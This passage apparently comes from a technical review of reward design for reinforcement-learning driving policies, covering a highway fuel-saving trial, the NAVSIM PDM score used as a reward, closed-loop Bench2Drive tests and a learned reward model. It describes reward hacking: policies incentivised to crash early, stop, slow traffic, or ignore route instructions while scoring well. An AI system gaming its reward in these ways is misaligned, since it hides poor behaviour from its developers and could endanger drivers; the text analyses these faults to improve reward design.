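| 4 | A small penalty that grows with the gap | Reasonable gaps, and 23% more miles per gallon for all traffic |
| 5 (used on the road) | A penalty for departing from a suggested speed replaces the small gap penalty | Reasonable gaps, and again 23% more miles per gallon |

The first reward consisted only of penalties, and none of them was for collisions. If a car loses 0.1 points at every step, it loses 50 points over a full drive of 500 steps, but only 1 point if it crashes at step 10 and the drive ends. The bonus in the second version removes this incentive to crash early only if it is larger than the average penalty per step, so the crashes may have continued because the bonus was too small.

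Agents trained to save fuel apparently also learned to stop. Jang and colleagues say the third version of the reward eliminated "stopping behavior", and they call stopping the degenerate solution to the energy problem. But none of the five rewards counted fuel alone, so the trial doesn't show what an agent trained only to save fuel would do.

The cause resembles the fault in the merge task. The designers wanted more miles per gallon, but the reward measured fuel per second. Suppose a car burns 2 ml a second at 25 m/s and 0.3 ml a second when idling. In 50 seconds, the moving car burns 100 ml and covers 1.25 km, while the idling car burns 15 ml and doesn't move. Jang and colleagues argue that the reward is equivalent to fuel economy because they sum it over a fixed length of road. But Lichtlé and colleagues trained on segments of fixed duration, in which a car can save fuel by covering less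 road.

The first two versions also left out the cars behind, so some policies saved fuel for the trained car without saving any for traffic as a whole. Counting the other 24 cars fixed this, but it would not by itself have prevented stopping, because cars stuck behind a stationary car idle too. The limits on the gap probably prevented stopping.

### Limits outside the reward

Lichtlé and colleagues' simulator overrides the policy when the gap to the car in front becomes too large or too small. It makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds 120 m, or six seconds at high speed, and brake hard if a cautious estimate of the time to a collision drops below six seconds. At 30 m/s, the braking rule keeps at least 30 m between two cars travelling at the same speed. The reward subtracts 0.6 points whenever the gap is outside these limits, so that the policy doesn't learn to rely on the overrides.

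On the road, the policy had even less freedom, because it could only change the settings of the car's ordinary cruise control, which kept its own safety functions. It chose a speed and a following distance of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. After complaints from drivers, the developers also kept the chosen speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The policy therefore could not park the car on the highway, even if its reward favoured doing so, although the cruise control could still stop the car behind stopped traffic.

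Another shortcut appeared on open roads in simulation. The policy intended for low speeds raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon, but it cut the average speed from 71.9 to 52.1 mph. The fuel economy gain was real, but it didn't account for the drivers' time. Several hand-designed controllers also slowed down, a sign that the suggested speeds were partly to blame. The developers used a second policy above 60 mph. With it, the cars averaged 72.1 mph in the same test and saved no fuel.

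These remedies depended on someone noticing each fault in simulation. The team did not penalise the policy for departing from human driving, and ordinary drivers would have been a poor reference policy because they create the waves. Imitating a hand-designed controller might have worked better. In a separate experiment described by Jang and colleagues, a policy cloned from such a controller saved 14.5% of energy on average, compared with 16.6% for the controller itself. The controller could also serve as the reference policy for a regularised agent, though the team did not try this.

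### What the cameras recorded

The trial lasted five days, but bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on the second day. A system of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch of the highway. Jang and colleagues analysed data from 7 to 9 am on the last three days and compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active trial car.

Vehicles close behind a trial car had less variable speeds and burned less fuel per second than those further back, as would be expected if traffic were smoother there. For the slower traffic on the final day, a measure of the combined spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 within 300 m of a trial car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 m.

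But the trial is weak evidence of a fuel saving. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how traffic would have moved without the trial cars, and that traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. The trial cars were not spread at random across lanes and times, so vehicles near them may have been in different traffic to begin with. The fuel figures are also estimates from a model that uses each vehicle's speed and acceleration.

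The fuel measure has the same fault as the early rewards. Vehicles near a trial car drove more slowly on average, which lowers fuel use per second even if fuel use per mile stays the same. Dividing each group's total fuel by its total distance would fix this. The 23% improvement in the table comes from simulation, and the analysis includes no such figure for the road.

Road testing also revealed faults unrelated to the reward. On the first day, the commanded speed defaulted to 59 mph when a car had stopped completely, and the cruise control reacted late. On the fourth day, the server that supplied the suggested speeds responded slowly or not at all. The developers fixed many such problems between runs.

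The trial shows that a policy trained among IDM cars can operate in real traffic when a conventional system limits its actions. Only the fifth version ran on the highway, so the trial can't confirm that the discarded rewards would have made the car crash or stop there. Testing the other versions on public roads would have been reckless. A closed track would be safer, but it would have few of the surprised and impatient drivers who make a real highway different from a simulated one.

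### A benchmark score used as a reward

Developers of camera-based driving models often start with imitation and then improve the model by reinforcement learning on the PDM (Predictive Driver Model) score. This is the official score of NAVSIM, the benchmark of short recorded scenes. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, give the formula:

$$\text{PDM score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

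$NC$ measures whether the car avoids causing collisions, and $DAC$ whether it stays on the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ whether the car avoids coming too close to a collision, and $C$ comfort. Each is between 0 and 1, and developers usually multiply the result by 100. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% progress scores about 92. A plan that keeps the car safely stopped can score 58, because it loses only the points for progress.

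A measure of good driving that is separate from the reward can reveal reward hacking, as commute time does in the merge task. Developers who train on the PDM score and then rank models by it lose this check, because a higher score could mean either that the model drives better or that it has exploited something the formula leaves out.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car told to take a side road can ignore the instruction, continue safely on the main road and still score highly on NAVSIM. NAVSIM's original formula also has no term for red lights or solid lane markings. The second version adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, but not for following the route.

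The formula also rewards careful drivers for hurrying. The recorded human drivers score 94.7 and lose nearly all their points on progress. They get full marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so a model can beat them meaningfully only by getting further in the same few seconds.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained two sizes of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, first by imitation and then with the PDM score as the reward. They also tried adding reward terms for following the route and obeying the law.

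| Model and training | No collisions | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, imitation | 97.5 | 89.7 | 93.0 | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| Smaller, PDM score | 96.9 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| Smaller, PDM score and extra terms | 97.4 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| Larger, imitation | 98.3 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| Larger, PDM score | 97.9 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
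| Larger, PDM score and extra terms | 98.1 | 95.6 | 94.1 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

Training on the PDM score made both models progress further and stay on the road more often, but they also collided slightly more often and had more near-collisions. The differences in safety are small, and the results have no error ranges. For the smaller model, the extra terms recovered most of the lost safety without changing the total score, so the two versions would rank equally by PDM score.

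### From recorded scenes to closed-loop driving

In NAVSIM's original version, the model submits one plan, and the recorded traffic doesn't react to it. In closed-loop driving, the car acts on its plan, sees the result and plans again, so small errors can build up. Chen and colleagues tested closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes. They trained the larger model by imitation on Bench2Drive's recordings, and then by reinforcement learning with three different rewards.

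| Training | Driving score | Successful routes | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned estimate of the PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDM score calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| PDM score and extra terms | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Using the PDM score as the reward raised both the driving score and the share of successful routes. But comfort fell by about two thirds, even though it is part of the formula. In the NAVSIM tests, both models scored 100 for comfort throughout. One plausible explanation is that each plan is smooth but consecutive plans differ, so switching between them causes a jerk that a test of single plans cannot detect.

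The same model, trained on NAVSIM's data, scored 87.9 on NAVSIM. That score is not comparable to the driving score of 55.0 on Bench2Drive, because the two benchmarks use different scales and Bench2Drive's routes contain staged hazards. Running many models on both benchmarks and comparing their rankings would give better evidence.

### A learned judge

The second row of the closed-loop table uses DriveReward's own reward model, a small vision-language model that rates a planned path from a front-camera image. It can rate plans without the detailed map and record of surrounding vehicles that the rule-based PDM score requires. It also rates whether a plan follows the route and obeys the law.

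Recorded driving contains few serious mistakes, so Chen and colleagues added bad plans to the training examples. A program calculated the PDM ratings and checked the route by comparing the plan's endpoint with that of the recorded drive. A larger language model judged legality, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither.

On 5,000 test examples, the reward model was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about legality 97.6% of the time. The legality figure mainly measures agreement with the larger model that supplied the labels, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The reward model also gets about one collision judgement in five wrong, which gives an agent many errors to exploit. A learned reward is still a proxy, and its faults are harder to find than those in a formula that people can read.

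Its practical results are mixed. As the only reward, it improved closed-loop driving less than the rule-based score did. When Chen and colleagues used it to choose among four plans in each NAVSIM scene, the average PDM score rose from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best plan would have given 93.0. It helped most when used to add the missing terms to the rule-based score, although comfort then fell further.

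### KL penalties in this tuning

Lian and colleagues' algorithm generates several plans for the same scene and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Its KL penalty compares the new policy with the one from the previous update, so, like PPO's limit on each update, it does not prevent the model from drifting gradually away from human driving.

The PaIR-Drive paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning after imitation can cause such drift, and that the result is sometimes worse than the original policy. PaIR-Drive instead trains the imitation and reinforcement learning parts separately. At test time, the imitation part proposes a path, the reinforcement learning part generates variations within set ranges, and a learned scorer picks one. This keeps the plans close to human-like driving without penalizing deviation from a fixed reference policy.

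A KL penalty towards a fixed imitation policy would be closer to the methods tested on the merge task. In NAVSIM's original set-up, it would be equivalent to an occupancy penalty, because one plan determines everything the car does in the scene. The same equivalence holds for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for closed-loop driving.

Recorded human driving is also an imperfect reference. Lian and colleagues found a driver on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and another turning left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. A penalty for departing from recorded behaviour could preserve such faults, though rare ones should have little influence on a policy cloned from many drivers.

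### Patient drivers and scenes that do not react

IDM drivers wait patiently and never react with anger or surprise, which is the simulator assumption that matters most for the blocked ramp. An agent can therefore learn that holding up other cars increases its reward, while the simulator omits some of the consequences.

The highway project gives a rough measure of how much other drivers' reactions matter. Lichtlé and colleagues first tested their policy in a single lane, where nobody could move into the gaps it left. They then let simulated drivers change lanes, with probabilities based on data from the real highway. With the policy controlling 4% of cars, the gain in miles per gallon fell from 20.0% to 15.4% on the recording with the most stop-and-go driving, and roughly halved on another, from 17.1% to 8.4%. On the two recordings with the smallest gains, the gain rose by about two percentage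 points.

Replayed traffic distorts the PDM score in a different way, because the recorded cars can't react to the plan being scored. If a plan cuts in front of another car but stays just within the limits on collision risk, it loses no points for the hard braking that, on a real road, it would cause in that car and the cars behind it.

The scenes also last only a few seconds. Even if every other car reacted as a human driver would, that is too short to show harm that builds up slowly, such as the delay behind a blocked ramp.
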